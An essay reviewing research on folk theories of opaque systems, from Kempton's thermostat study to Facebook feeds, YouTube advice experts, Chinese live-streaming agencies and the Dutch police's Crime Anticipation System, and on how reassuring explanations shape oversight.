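# Reassuring folk theories of opaque systems and their effect on oversight

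## What a folk theory of an opaque system is, and when it reassures

An opaque system is one whose outputs people can see without seeing how it produces them. Credit scores, search rankings, social media feeds and large AI models are examples. A shopkeeper wants to appear higher on Google, a bank's customer wants to know why the loan fell through, and a regulator has to decide whether the bank broke a rule. Most people in these positions rely on a short causal story about what the system responds to, which researchers call a folk theory. Some build their own, and others get one from a consultant, an agency, an analyst or an employee of the company that runs the system. A folk theory may be roughly right or badly wrong, and it may lead its holder to look harder at the system or to stop looking. Its effect on scrutiny matters most when the holder's job is to check the system.

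### Why people cannot see inside

The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine thinks* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring. Companies and states deliberately keep some systems secret. Even without secrecy, most people lack the technical skill to read the code. Machine-learning systems, which derive their rules from data, are hard to follow even for someone with full access and the right training, because of how they work and the scale at which they run. Christin (2020), in *The ethnographer and the algorithm*, counts size as a separate source. Google's internet services run on more than two billion lines of code, so even the programmers often cannot tell which part produced a particular decision.

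How well someone can explain an opaque system depends on why it is opaque. If people only lack the skill to read it, a trained person can read it and tell them what it does. If the owner keeps it secret, an outside consultant sees the same outputs as the client and has to guess, perhaps with more practice. If the system is opaque because it is complex, even the company's own engineers may have little better than a folk theory. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and computations, exists largely because of this last problem.

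### The thermostat that people treat as a valve

The anthropologist Willett Kempton found that many people misunderstand how a home thermostat works, though it is barely opaque. Its workings aren't secret, and anyone who takes the cover off will find a switch that reacts to temperature. Kempton's *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986) also gives a definition of folk theory that is still useful. A folk theory is "folk" because a group shares it and its members learn it from everyday experience and from each other, whereas specialists learn theirs from scientific literature or experiments. It is a "theory" because it uses abstractions that apply to similar situations, lets people make predictions and guides what they do. Under this definition, a folk theory can be true.

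Kempton's Michigan informants had two theories of how a thermostat works. On the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady. Heating engineers regard this as simplified but correct. On the valve theory, the dial sets how much heat the furnace puts out. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, compared it to a car's gas pedal, saying that the further you push the lever, the more power the system puts out.

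Kempton estimated from fairly patchy evidence that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. Of 12 informants interviewed in depth, two described the whole theory and at least three more described part of it. In a Welsh study, 62% of residents thought a cold house would warm up sooner with the dial turned to full. In an unpublished survey of 43 students in Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% would have turned the dial past the temperature they wanted, depending on what the researchers had asked them beforehand.

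Under Bill's theory, a higher thermostat setting means a larger flow of heat, so when he comes home cold on a winter evening, he turns the dial up high to warm the house faster. The furnace has only one speed, so the air reaches 68°F no sooner than if he had set the dial to 68°F. At bedtime, the theory gives him a reason to turn the dial down, because a smaller flow of heat should burn less fuel. Turning it down does save fuel, but the reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its walls and roof. He wastes fuel when he turns the dial up and forgets about it, because the furnace then heats the house far past the temperature he wanted.

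One of Kempton's informants had a husband who held the correct theory, the feedback theory, but still misjudged how to save fuel. He wrongly insisted that turning the heat down to 55°F overnight saved nothing, since the furnace would have to warm every object in the house back up to 65°F. Rewarming the objects only replaces the heat they gave off while the furnace was idle, and the cooler house loses less heat in the meantime. With 35°F outside, a house at 55°F loses heat about two thirds as fast as a house at 65°F. Kempton worried that converting everyone to the feedback theory might waste more fuel than it saved, if people then stopped turning the heat down at night.

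Kempton is probably a little too kind to the valve theory. A person who holds the feedback theory can also learn about heat loss and turn the dial up when cold. The evidence that the theories drive behaviour is also weaker than it seems from the interviews. Researchers at Princeton had logged hourly thermostat settings in 26 New Jersey townhouses, and one household changed its setting nearly every waking hour, as someone who held the valve theory might. But Kempton could not interview that household, and concedes that a family quarrel over the temperature could have produced the same pattern. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* followed the radiator settings of 47 flats for 12 months and found that 24.5% of households hardly touched the controls, so a theory of how the controls work can make little difference to what those households do.

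### From dials to feeds

A person with a wrong theory of how a thermostat works still finds out whether the room gets warm. Users of a social media feed get much less feedback, because they never see the posts that the feed left out.

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, showed how badly this can mislead people. They asked 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted a story for all her friends to see, and to say whether it would appear in their News Feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) thought it would, because they did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. They supposed that they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or logged in too seldom. The researchers then showed each participant two columns, one with everything their friends had posted and the other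 with what Facebook had put in the feed. Several participants had assumed that the missing friends never posted. One thought a friend with family troubles had closed her account. The woman whose words became the paper's title had taken a friend's absence from her feed to mean that they weren't really close.

All of these explanations put the cause in the user or the friend, so none gave anyone a reason to ask about the filter. Eslami and colleagues also found that awareness of the filter did not differ noticeably with years on Facebook or number of friends. The people who knew about it had tinkered with their settings and posted things themselves. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew, and they could see how many people each post reached. The sample is small and local, but the pattern makes sense, because people learn little from long exposure to outputs unless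 they have something to compare them with.

The phrase "folk theory" came into research on social media feeds along with Kempton's study of thermostats. *First I “like” it, then I hide it* describes ten folk theories of how Facebook's feed chose its stories, collected from interviews with 40 users. It cites Kempton's study, as Quartz reported in *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories” about how it works*. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, asked 3,375 people for metaphors that captured how they understood Facebook's feed and Twitter.

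DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues studied where folk theories come from in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018). They interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 about Facebook, Twitter or Instagram, and had them arrange cards to show how they thought the platform decided who would see their posts. Nearly all drew on what they had noticed on the platform, and half also drew on articles or friends. One participant suspected that likes and comments mattered and became sure when a boyfriend agreed, but he had got the idea from a Reddit post. Such agreement feels like confirmation but may add no evidence.

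DeVito and colleagues argue that people judge these theories by usefulness: a theory is "good enough" if it helps them get what they want. One student decided that hashtags drove distribution on Instagram. Whether or not this was true, after the student began using them, the posts got more attention from the friends in India they were meant for. Seventeen of the 28 participants held their theories loosely and revised them when the interviewers brought out new cards. Eight held on to theirs, and some of them claimed expertise. Those eight had mostly worked out their theories alone from what they saw on the platform.

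A "good enough" folk theory is sufficient for someone who wants a photo to reach friends, but an inspector needs to know about the cases where the theory fails.

### Experts, overseers and reassurance

Many people prefer to get their theory from someone who seems to know. An intermediary expert explains an opaque system to the people who depend on it or oversee it. In *Algorithmic experts*, Bishop (2020) studies consultants who sell theories of YouTube's algorithm to people who make videos for a living, and compares them to the search engine optimisers who sell businesses an assurance of visibility on Google. She calls their product "algorithmic lore", a mixture of experimental data, theorising and assumptions made into a narrative and sold as advice. Agencies that manage live-streamers do similar work, as do data scientists who explain a model to the colleagues who must act on it.

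Oversight means checking a system and being able to correct, restrict or stop it. Regulators, legislatures, auditors, managers and individual users can all do this. A driver who watches a car steer itself, with a foot near the brake, is an overseer in the full sense. A Facebook user has much weaker oversight, limited to a few settings and the option to leave.

A folk theory is reassuring when it makes a system seem understood, fair or controllable and so lowers the pressure to look further. Such a theory need not comfort the person who holds it. The Facebook user who thought a friend had grown distant may have found no comfort in that belief, but did not suspect the feed. A reassuring theory can also be true, since some lenders do treat their applicants fairly. But a fair lender and an unfair one can give the same account of how they treat applicants, and an overseer who has only that account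 cannot tell which is which.

Advice videos about YouTube's algorithm can suggest both that the system is fair and that creators can control it. MacDonald (2023), in *How It Actually Works*, argues that the self-styled experts' knowledge is largely speculative and that their videos lend legitimacy to YouTube's claim that its algorithm is objective. A creator who accepts that claim will blame the video for poor results and not question the ranking. Urban (2026), in *Learning the algorithm*, analysed 179 YouTube videos about the algorithm and found that they present visibility as something a disciplined creator can optimise. Urban thinks creators are far more able to interpret the numbers on a dashboard than to change what the system does. The Facebook users in Illinois may also have felt more control than they had. When Eslami's team wrote to them months later, 21 of the 30 who replied reported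 adjusting settings or limiting their likes to steer the feed, and participants said they felt more in control. These self-reports cannot show whether the steering worked.

A folk theory can also be worrying. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (Perry and Ammari, 2026) reports interviews with 16 drivers of partly self-driving cars in the United States, 12 of them Tesla owners, about moments such as when the car hands control back. One Tesla driver said this never happened without a reason, because the car lacked the input it needed. Another had read about the autopilot switching off just before accidents, and believed it handed control back to her whenever things got slightly confusing. She had also cut back her use of some features after a news report about a crash. Her theory gives a driver far more reason to watch the road than the first driver's explanation of the same event.

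Alarm can cause problems too. A third driver, who trusted nothing the car did, kept his hands ready to grab the wheel in a split second and found it exhausting. Perry and Ammari warn that such constant watchfulness can tire drivers and dull their awareness. Interviews cannot show whether either theory of the handover is right, and only one of the 16 participants supplied the car's data logs.

### Four links between a story and a decision

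The worry about reassuring folk theories combines four claims. Somebody makes a story, out of certain materials and for certain reasons. The story is accurate to some degree. It changes an overseer's judgement of the system. The overseer then acts differently, by approving, inspecting, complaining or leaving things alone. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. The valve theory of thermostats is inaccurate, but people who hold it still turn the heating down at night, while the husband with the accurate theory wanted to leave it on. A false story does no harm to oversight if the regulator ignores it, but a regulator who treats a true story as complete can do a lot of harm.

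Each link needs different evidence. Interviews and long observation of the people who tell the stories show how the stories get made and who is harmed by them. This fieldwork provides little evidence of whether the stories are accurate, because the researcher usually cannot see inside the system either. Checking accuracy requires evidence from inside, such as leaked documents, sworn testimony, published code or, for a language model, technical tests of whether an explanation matches what the network computes. Even good evidence of this kind can go out of date when the company changes the system.

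The best evidence on how explanations affect judgement comes from experiments. Researchers give an explanation to some people and withhold it from others, plant errors in the system's output, and count how many each group catches. This isolates the effect of the explanation, but usually on volunteers doing short tasks with little at stake. Laws, hearings and enforcement cases show what real overseers did after someone explained a system to them, but seldom what they would have done without the explanation.

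Few studies follow a story through all four links. Kempton came closer than most. He could consult engineers about the furnace, and he had interviews about the dial and two years of recorded settings, but the interviews and recordings came from different households.

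## Fieldwork with people who explain feeds and search rankings for a living

Unlike the valve theory of thermostats, theories of feeds and search rankings make money for some of the people who offer them. A shop or a video maker can lose a living when a ranking changes, and many will pay someone who seems to understand it. Several researchers have spent months or years among the people who sell this understanding. In the closest of these studies, *Institutionalizing Folk Theories of Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that agency staff in China's live-streaming industry gave one account of the algorithm to each other and another to the streamers they managed.

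### Two accounts of the same algorithm

Chinese live-streamers sing, dance or chat on camera, often late into the night, and live mainly on digital gifts that viewers buy, which work like tips. Most get no base salary, and the platform keeps a large share of the gifts. Audience size depends heavily on whether the platform recommends the stream. Streamers usually work on platforms such as Douyin through agencies, known in the trade as multi-channel networks, which recruit and train them, rent them equipment and supervise their work.

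Xiao's team observed three agencies in Beijing and Changsha from April to December 2023 and learned some basic streaming skills. They also interviewed 24 streamers and 13 staff from seven agencies. Of the 24 streamers, 21 reported earning no more than 6,000 RMB (about $840) a month.

The agencies' staff do not know how the platforms choose what to recommend. "We don't have backend access," one explained, and what they know comes from trial and error. A manager described streamers who had good lighting, a great voice and an engaged audience and still got no visibility, and admitted that "we don't really know why." So the agencies recruit a large batch of attractive newcomers, spend little on each, wait to see which ones the platform recommends, and put their money behind those few.

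Streamers hear that the algorithm is fair, that they can learn how it works and that it rewards effort. Seven recalled being told at their induction that "the algorithm doesn't care who you are, only what you do." This appealed to people from rural or migrant backgrounds, and to women, who expected prejudice in other jobs. The claim may be true, but the staff who made it had never seen inside the algorithm. A streamer who believes it has no reason to ask whether the platform favours some faces or accents over others.

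The two accounts overlap a good deal. The manager who admitted not knowing why streams failed also explained the problem with the advice. Average looks or poor equipment may well hurt a streamer's chances, but good looks and good equipment will not necessarily secure recommendations, and the company's own data did not show that they did. Staff see the checklist as things that might be necessary, while streamers hear that it is enough.

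### How a guess becomes a rule

One rule on the checklist is that "streams under 40 minutes won't get recommended." Xiao and colleagues describe the stages that such rules go through, but they do not trace this one back to the first person who suspected it.

Staff begin by comparing all their streamers, noting whose streams the platform recommended and whose it did not. This gives them an advantage over a lone streamer, who sees only their own results.

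It is easy to draw the wrong conclusion from a pattern in streaming results. Suppose a platform ignores stream length, and every stream has a 1% chance of winning a recommendation in each minute on air. A stream of *t* minutes then has a 1 − 0.99^*t* chance of winning at least one, which is 18% after 20 minutes, 33% after 40 and 60% after 90. A manager who saw that short streams seldom did well could easily conclude that the platform has a 40-minute cut-off when it has none. Some streams could also be short because they were doing badly, since streamers without an audience give up early and those with a crowd stay on. Or the platform may really have a cut-off. An agency glancing over its records would see much the same thing in all three cases.

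Next, the rule goes into the onboarding material, the weekly coaching sessions and the agency's chat groups, alongside others such as streaming three times a week and being excited in the first five minutes. By then, any "maybe" once attached to it is gone. Managers do not always present such rules as orders. One streamer's manager would mention that other people who did a certain thing tended to get recommended more, and might then show screenshots. Such screenshots come from people who succeeded and leave out those who did the same thing and failed.

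Finally, some streamers follow the advice and fail anyway. A streamer who stopped after 30 minutes broke the 40-minute rule. One who failed after streaming for an hour has not disproved it, because the rule doesn't guarantee that long streams will succeed, and the manager can find another fault. One streamer bought a Sony camera for 10,000 RMB on her agency's advice, and when nothing changed, the agency suggested better make-up or a new background. Only a short stream that took off would count against the 40-minute rule, and streamers who obey the rule don't make short streams, so the better an agency enforces it, the less likely anyone is to find out that it is wrong.

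One manager told the researchers, "Most streamers think it's their fault. That's what keeps them going." A streamer described smiling through exhaustion in case that was the day the algorithm noticed. The belief offers little comfort, but streamers who hold it scrutinize their own faces, lighting and working hours instead of the platform and the agency.

### Why certainty sells

Streamers pay most of the cost of following the advice. The Sony camera cost its owner more than three months of streaming income. One streamer paid nearly 3,000 RMB a month for a private studio, on reported earnings of 1,000 to 3,500. Another realized in the third month that spending on rent, clothes and equipment had led to debt, but by then felt too invested to quit. Agencies encourage established performers to buy a Shure microphone through them for 4,000 RMB, about 1,500 more than it costs elsewhere, though the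 agencies' price includes a mixing console and technical support.

A technician explained that streamers first rent equipment from the agency, then spend more if they start to earn. If they earn nothing, the agency still has the rent. An executive at another agency said that streamers who believe in the algorithm will work hard for free, which is the best case for any company.

An agency in this position has little reason to hedge. A recruit who hears "we don't know" will probably prefer an agency that claims to know, and nobody can easily prove the confident agency wrong. The staff had doubts but kept them from the streamers, so they don't fit the "certainty trough", sociologists' term for the confidence of people who rely on a technology without having made it.

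The agencies also know, or could easily work out without access to the platform, what share of their recruits ever make a living. Their business depends on this figure, and it is more useful than any theory of the algorithm, but Xiao and colleagues describe no agency that shared it with recruits. Several staff also had tactics they thought did raise visibility, such as adding large numbers of real users' accounts as followers of a new streamer or sending a group of verified accounts into the stream together. The agencies seldom spent that kind of money on ordinary streamers and gave them the advice about lighting instead.

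Many streamers were nonetheless grateful. The agencies had given equipment and training to people with little education and few other ways to earn, and decent lighting and sound surely matter to viewers whatever the algorithm does. This picture may be too favourable to the agencies. They helped the researchers find interviewees, so people who walked out after a month are probably missing, and one member of the team had worked extensively with agencies. That possible bias makes the staff's candour more believable, but interviews with 13 staff from seven companies cannot show how common the double account is across the industry.

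### Experts who depend on YouTube

The two American consultants Bishop followed have no power over the people they advise. Matthew Patrick, known as MatPat, had a gaming channel with 11 million subscribers in 2018 and also ran a consulting business. Matt Gielen made his name with an article on reverse engineering YouTube's algorithm and then founded a consultancy. They reach creators through videos, talks and paid advice. Bishop interviewed Gielen and went to workshops on "hacking" the algorithm during three years of fieldwork in the YouTube industry.

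Both men present their advice as based on data, and they do have some data. Gielen's came from an animation channel, and Patrick illustrated his points with channels about gadgets, animals and skateboarding. One of Gielen's charts, a plot of hundreds of coloured dots, put the best video length at 10 to 13 minutes but didn't show who had made the videos or what they were about. Bishop points out that this advice may not apply to someone who makes videos about parenting or disability, and that the data left out even beauty, a large commercial genre.

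Better tests are possible, but the experts have reason to avoid them. Patrick once said he wanted to ask his audience to unsubscribe and subscribe again, to measure whether fresh subscribers bring more views, but admitted he had never dared. A test like this needs a big channel, whose owner risks the most by annoying YouTube or losing subscribers.

Bishop mainly criticizes these experts for posing as YouTube's adversaries while teaching creators to do what YouTube wants. They presented a publicly available 2016 paper by YouTube engineers as a secret they had uncovered. Gielen told creators to stick to a single topic, and YouTube's training site also recommends consistency. Patrick told them to make back-to-school videos in late August because advertisers spend then, and television has long planned its programming around advertisers' spending too.

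Bishop calls the experts' agreement with YouTube's guidance complicity, but it could also be innocent: if the guidance is honest, an expert who has worked out the truth will agree with it. Bishop's fieldwork cannot settle which explanation is right. Either way, a creator who hires an expert to check what YouTube says gets little independent confirmation.

An exchange at a convention shows more directly how an expert can stop someone's questions. A woman with a science channel said that her audience had once been evenly split between men and women but had become 90% men as the channel grew. She asked how to reach more women, and the expert replied that women aren't as interested in science. Yet her early audience had been half female, and Bishop had heard the same expert explain in lectures that YouTube's algorithm takes gender into account when it distributes videos. The ranking may have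 contributed to the change the woman noticed, but the expert gave her a reason not to look into it. Patrick complained that creators who wrongly accuse YouTube of hiding their videos do "so much damage", around the time LGBTQ creators were protesting that YouTube's restricted mode discriminated against them. It is reasonable to ask people for evidence, as Bishop partly concedes, but YouTube owned much of the relevant data.

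MacDonald goes further and calls the experts' videos "market devices", or tools that help create a market. Besides backing YouTube's claim to objectivity, the videos teach creators to value their work by YouTube's metrics, encourage them to build and manage audiences, and give them reasons to carry on when the work does not pay. This last effect sounds very like that of the Chinese agencies. MacDonald's argument is about effects, so it can hold even when the expert sincerely wants to help. But showing that the videos keep creators going would require comparing those who watched them with those who did not.

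Urban has the broadest evidence on what the videos teach. She presented an analysis of 179 of them in Glasgow in July 2026. Bruns (2026), in *How User Understandings of Algorithmic Governance Serve to Extend the Power*, noted that she had found eight folk theories, on topics such as the algorithm's mechanics, the metrics to improve and the psychology of audiences. All eight made creators responsible for their own success or failure. Urban attributes the gap between reading the dashboard and controlling the results to the system itself, which works with probabilities, pursues several goals at once and keeps changing.

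The staff in Xiao's agencies know that gap well. Bruns reports Urban's stronger claim that learning about the algorithm does not necessarily empower people and draws them deeper into its control. This is harder to accept, because a collection of videos shows what creators hear, but little about what they can achieve afterwards. The argument that control is impossible rests on general facts about machine learning, but a system can be probabilistic and changeable and still respond quite reliably to a better title, for example.

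### Consultants and their clients

Search engine optimisation, the trade of getting websites to rank higher on Google, is older and larger than the trade of explaining feeds. *Outside the industry, nobody knows what we do* (2020), which reports interviews with 15 German search optimisers and content providers, describes it as a multi-billion-dollar industry. Unlike a streamer hoping the algorithm will promote them, a shop that hires a search consultant can roughly check the advice by looking up its own ranking afterwards.

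Malte Ziewitz of Cornell University did fieldwork with search consultants in the United Kingdom and found that much of their work consists of judging what Google will tolerate. The sociologist Kozlowska (2021) retells one of his cases in *Rethinking Gaming*. In 2011 *The New York Times* revealed that links from irrelevant pages had helped the retailer J.C. Penney rise in the search results, and Google pushed it back down. Google publishes guidelines on good and bad techniques, but many cases fall in between. Kozlowska asks, for example, whether trading links is acceptable if paying for them is not, and whether it matters if a struggling small business does it rather than a big retailer.

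A search consultant therefore needs a theory of what Google punishes as well as what it rewards. This gives the consultant a reason to warn clients, since a penalty would embarrass them both. Ivanova (2025), in *Algorithmic Labor As a Game*, adds that businesses hold the specialists responsible for a website's visibility, although the specialists cannot control Google, their competitors or what people search for. In the Chinese agencies, advisers pass the blame to the people who follow their advice, whereas search specialists seem to get the blame themselves and probably have more reason to be careful about what they promise.

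Consultants can also be a nuisance to the company that runs the system. In *Interrupting Platforms*, Ziewitz describes them as uninvited guests who have helped both to maintain Google Search and to subvert it, and who have long focused on loopholes. They have recently begun helping clients appear in chatbots' answers. Someone who looks for loopholes examines a system much more closely than someone who repeats its guidelines, but the findings go to clients rather than regulators.

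Between 2022 and 2024, a German public broadcaster made YouTube videos about social science with three scholars, two of whom also kept field notes as ethnographers. Five consultants, four of them on the broadcaster's staff, ran a three-day workshop on how to do well with YouTube's algorithm. They asked the scholars to picture one ideal viewer with an interest in social science, and to hide the books, papers and names of theories that might put other people off. The sceptical scholars spent a day inventing ideal viewers and found the advice contradictory. One consultant conceded that the chance of reaching any particular group was always very low. The consultants' claim that the algorithm had moved from counting clicks to measuring viewers' satisfaction came from YouTube's own website.

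The scholars followed much of the advice anyway. A video about the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's theory of habitus, or how people absorb the norms of the society they grow up in, now had to explain why we love what we have. The scholars also dropped technical phrases, avoided theories that would not fit the new format, and ended videos with practical tips, although they worried that the theories weren't meant to provide any. Their funding depended on results, and one target was seven videos with at least 10,000 views each.

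The scholars were parties to the dispute and may have been hard on the consultants. Streamers mostly worked harder because they believed the story, but the scholars changed their work although they doubted it, because the people who controlled the money judged videos by their view counts.

### Advice that works without being true

The best defence of the experts, who have come off rather badly so far, is that their theories can be "good enough" for a creator whether or not they are true, like the student's theory about Instagram hashtags. *Practical knowledge of algorithms* (Cotter, 2022) builds on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something. Researchers have mostly asked what facts people know about algorithms. Cotter argues that a feel for how to get things done around an algorithm, developed within a particular community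 and in line with its values, is also legitimate knowledge and does not require technical expertise.

Her example is BreadTube, a loose network of left-wing YouTubers and their viewers. She read their online discussions and interviewed 20 of them, mostly in early 2020. Many believed that YouTube's algorithm pushes creators to compete and rewards quarrels. They responded by promoting smaller channels, especially those of creators of colour, even when they expected to lose out. One creator opened each video with a new spooky sketch that included a plug for a smaller channel, so that viewers wouldn't skip it. Another reported losing subscribers after interviewing lesser-known creators but continued to feature them.

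Cotter did not measure whether these tactics brought the network more viewers. She argues that they helped members live up to their commitment to solidarity, so the theory may have worked for that purpose without increasing viewership. BreadTube's theory was also far from reassuring, because its members thought the system was rigged and said so constantly.

A false theory such as the 40-minute rule can help streamers or waste their time, depending on how the system works. Suppose again that each minute on air brings a 1% chance of a recommendation. Nothing special happens at 40 minutes, but a streamer who follows the rule and stays on for 60 minutes instead of 30 raises the chance of a recommendation from 26% to 45%. Now suppose that long streams only look successful because streamers with a crowd stay on. Following the rule then adds half an hour a night and gains nothing. Streamers would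 find it hard to tell the two situations apart.

Experts can also pool evidence that individuals lack, and be open about how weak it is. In *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip*, Bishop (2019) argues that beauty vloggers produce knowledge when they swap observations, even if nobody can verify it. One vlogger learned about disruptions mostly from disgruntled friends, because YouTube usually said that nothing was happening. The Internet Creators Guild, a creators' organisation, collected such reports into a "Platform Changelog" of suspected changes that YouTube had not confirmed. Membership cost between $75 and $500 a year, and another vlogger told Bishop that she could not afford to join when the guild started.

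Some people use what they learn about an algorithm to complain publicly. *User-generated accountability* analyses 250 videos in which creators criticised YouTube, for example over its automated enforcement, poor communication and discrimination. Most of these creators also acknowledged what they liked about the platform. Their criticism is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning about the system only ties people more closely to it.

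Cotter says that practical knowledge may differ in areas such as criminal sentencing and credit scoring. A YouTuber can try something new and see what happens, but a defendant awaiting sentence cannot experiment and a mortgage applicant gets very few tries, so neither has much chance to develop this knowledge.

### Whether the advice is accurate

None of these researchers could check the experts' theories against the systems themselves, and Xiao and colleagues say they did not assess whether the agencies' theories were technically valid. Their interviews are good evidence that staff told streamers things the staff themselves did not believe, but poor evidence about the platforms, since the staff's private view could be wrong too. For example, an agency that spends very little on each recruit has its own reasons to believe that success is mostly luck.

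Bishop's criticisms of the YouTube experts also don't show that their advice is wrong. She faults it for narrow data and untested assumptions, but poorly supported advice sometimes turns out to be right. For Google and X, leaked documents, court testimony or published code now allow some comparison between experts' explanations and the actual systems.

The fieldwork also cannot show what would have happened to the streamers without the story. Xiao's team did not follow them over time. If the streamers had been told their real odds, some might have quit sooner and avoided the debt, and others might have given up just before they found an audience.

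An agency could test a rule as simple as the 40-minute one without seeing inside the platform. If it has 40 streamers who each stream three times a week, it has 480 streams every four weeks. It could randomly assign each one a length of 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 minutes and see whether recommendations jump at 40 minutes or rise gradually with length. Xiao's team found that the agencies rarely put much effort into decoding the algorithm because they did not think it was worth the trouble.

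## Fieldwork with staff who explain a model to those who act on it

*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports a 31-month study of the Dutch police, who built a model to predict crime and had staff explain it to managers. By the end, these staff had largely replaced the model's predictions with their own judgement, and the managers who acted on their advice did not know. The staff were better placed to understand their model than the live-streaming agencies, which had to guess because the platforms gave them no access. They could phone the developers and compare predictions with what happened.

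### What the model predicted

A team of data scientists at the Dutch police built the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) to help managers decide where and when to send officers. It covered common crimes with a high impact on victims, such as burglary, car theft and robbery. The team took the idea from PredPol, an American product, but built its own version to keep police data in-house and control what went into the model. They left out data on individuals to prevent profiling.

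CAS divided the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres. *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021), a doctoral thesis with a fuller account of the fieldwork, lists 47 variables that the model used. Nineteen described the population of a square, such as its average house price and number of one-parent households. The other 28 described its crime, such as the time since the last burglary. For each square, the team collected three years of these figures at two-week intervals, and recorded whether a crime had followed within the next two weeks.

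The model was a logistic regression, one of the simplest methods in machine learning. It multiplies each variable by a weight and adds the results to a fixed starting value to get a score *s*, then converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). Training chooses the weights that best fit past data. Every week the system made new predictions and coloured the riskiest squares on a map, with darker colours for higher probabilities. Users could view each four-hour block of the week separately.

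### Why the police put someone in between

Police managers had little interest in the map, and one told a member of the intelligence staff, "You lost me at http." The lead developer, whom the researchers call Dennis, described police officers as "very eager to act and not very eager to think" and expected them to ignore a prediction that came without reasons.

*Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) describes how information officers in the police became "intelligence officers" in 2013. Information officers were back-office staff who looked things up in databases for their colleagues. The job had low status, and one of them described it as a shelter for police officers with back problems or illnesses. The new job description was longer and added interpreting data.

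In 2015 the police tried CAS out in five large cities. Evaluators from the police academy then suggested that intelligence officers correct each prediction for local changes, such as a burglar's arrest, add details such as the usual method of break-in, and explain why the model expected a crime there. But the officers received only coloured squares on a map, without the reasons for the predictions. The data scientists saw no problem with this because they assumed that access to the police databases would be enough. One of them said that intelligence officers didn't have to deal with "any kind of technical stuff" because "they just get the maps."

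The police were therefore asking for causal explanations from people who could not know what the model had responded to, so folk theories were probably all they could get.

### The messenger

At first the intelligence officers passed along every prediction. Each week they opened the map, picked a crime type and a four-hour block, and wrote down any coloured squares. Covering four crime types and six blocks a day for seven days took 168 selections. They typed the results into a Word document, with one line for each prediction listing the crime, day, time and neighbourhood.

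The intelligence officers didn't know what the predictions meant, but were afraid of leaving out one that might come true. One of them, Eva, assumed that the managers probably knew what was behind the predictions. The managers didn't, and they later assumed that the officers did. A manager called Harry explained that he went along with recommendations because people who knew CAS had presumably thought about them.

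The managers found the lists too long and too vague. Rudy, another manager, said they were quick to ignore predictions that were too broad. Managers received the model's full output only at this stage, and they made little use of it.

### The interpreter

The intelligence officers then tried to find out why squares turned red. They asked the data scientists for a tool that would show the reasons for each prediction. Wendy, one of the longest-serving officers, would have been satisfied with the top three variables. The data scientists explained the basic technique and sent a list of all the variables, but the list didn't show which ones mattered for a particular square. They maintained that the mathematics was probably beyond human reasoning.

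This is hard to accept for a logistic regression. Suppose a typical square has a score of −4, or a probability of about 2%. In one square, a run of recent burglaries adds 1.8 to the score and the make-up of its households adds 0.4. The score is now −1.8 and the probability about 14%, with most of the increase coming from the recent burglaries. A computer can do this sum for every square on the map. The results need careful interpretation, because the split between variables that rise and fall together is somewhat arbitrary and a large contribution doesn't prove a cause, but they would have been much better than no explanation.

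Waardenburg treats the gap between the model and human interpretation as impassable, and describes the model's logic as opaque in practice even to its developers, because of the size of the data, the number of predictions and the automatic updates. These factors make it hard to follow every prediction, but the intelligence officers only needed to follow a few. The obstacle looks at least partly organisational, because the data scientists worked in a different building, met the intelligence officers about twice a year and had other projects.

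Fred, another intelligence officer, explained that the right response to a flagged area depended on why the model had flagged it, which he could not find out. He could suggest that police officers drive around an area flagged for past crimes, but if the model had flagged it because its residents had money, the police should warn them to improve their locks.

So the intelligence officers went to the police databases and worked backwards from the predictions. They wondered, for example, why CAS so often predicted burglaries in the morning. People who come home from work to find a broken window can only report that it happened between, say, 08:00 and 18:00. The officers concluded that the data scientists were counting such burglaries at the start of the period, which would make them cluster at 08:00. They suggested another method, and the data scientists replied that their own was the only scientifically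 proven one. When an officer pointed out that CAS was predicting car burglaries in a place where cars were not allowed, Dennis answered that it was a parking area.

Dennis may have been right about the parking area, and Waardenburg does not settle the point. But the intermediaries had noticed something odd, found a likely cause and reported it to the people who could fix it, which is what an overseer would want them to do. After a few such replies, they stopped trying.

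The intelligence officers got on much better with the police. They sat down with police officers to discuss printed predictions and ask for their views. Managers wanted something short, with suspects if possible, so the intelligence officers cut the weekly list from an average of 28 time blocks to five, and from about 56 locations to two. They added notes on old locks, student housing or a nearby rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts, and sometimes the names of people who had committed crimes in the area before.

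The notes made the predictions easier to believe, but nobody knew whether locks or ex-convicts affected the model's score. The intelligence officers also changed what the managers saw by deleting burglary predictions for places with no burglary in the previous week, although the model already took recent burglaries into account. On one shift, Louisa had to choose between two hotspots that came up regularly and two that had never appeared before. She and her colleague Ben chose the new ones because they thought police officers would get bored with the same places.

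Managers were delighted with the shorter version. Around the same time, burglaries in the area fell by 47% in a year, the station won a national award for it, and the managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. Waardenburg notes that burglars may have moved on to cybercrime. Even if the police caused the fall, they had been following a heavily edited list, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model worked.

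### The curator

The intelligence officers now had a regular slot of about 20 minutes at management meetings, and they trusted CAS less than ever. Their department head, Rick, told them that human intelligence was "by definition smarter than algorithmic systems." They asked the local IT desk for an Excel-based tool for storing and labeling police reports and looking for patterns. It calculated the usual time of a crime from a weighted average of the periods victims had reported, which dealt with the problem of the morning burglaries. It made no predictions, but the officers could see how it reached its results.

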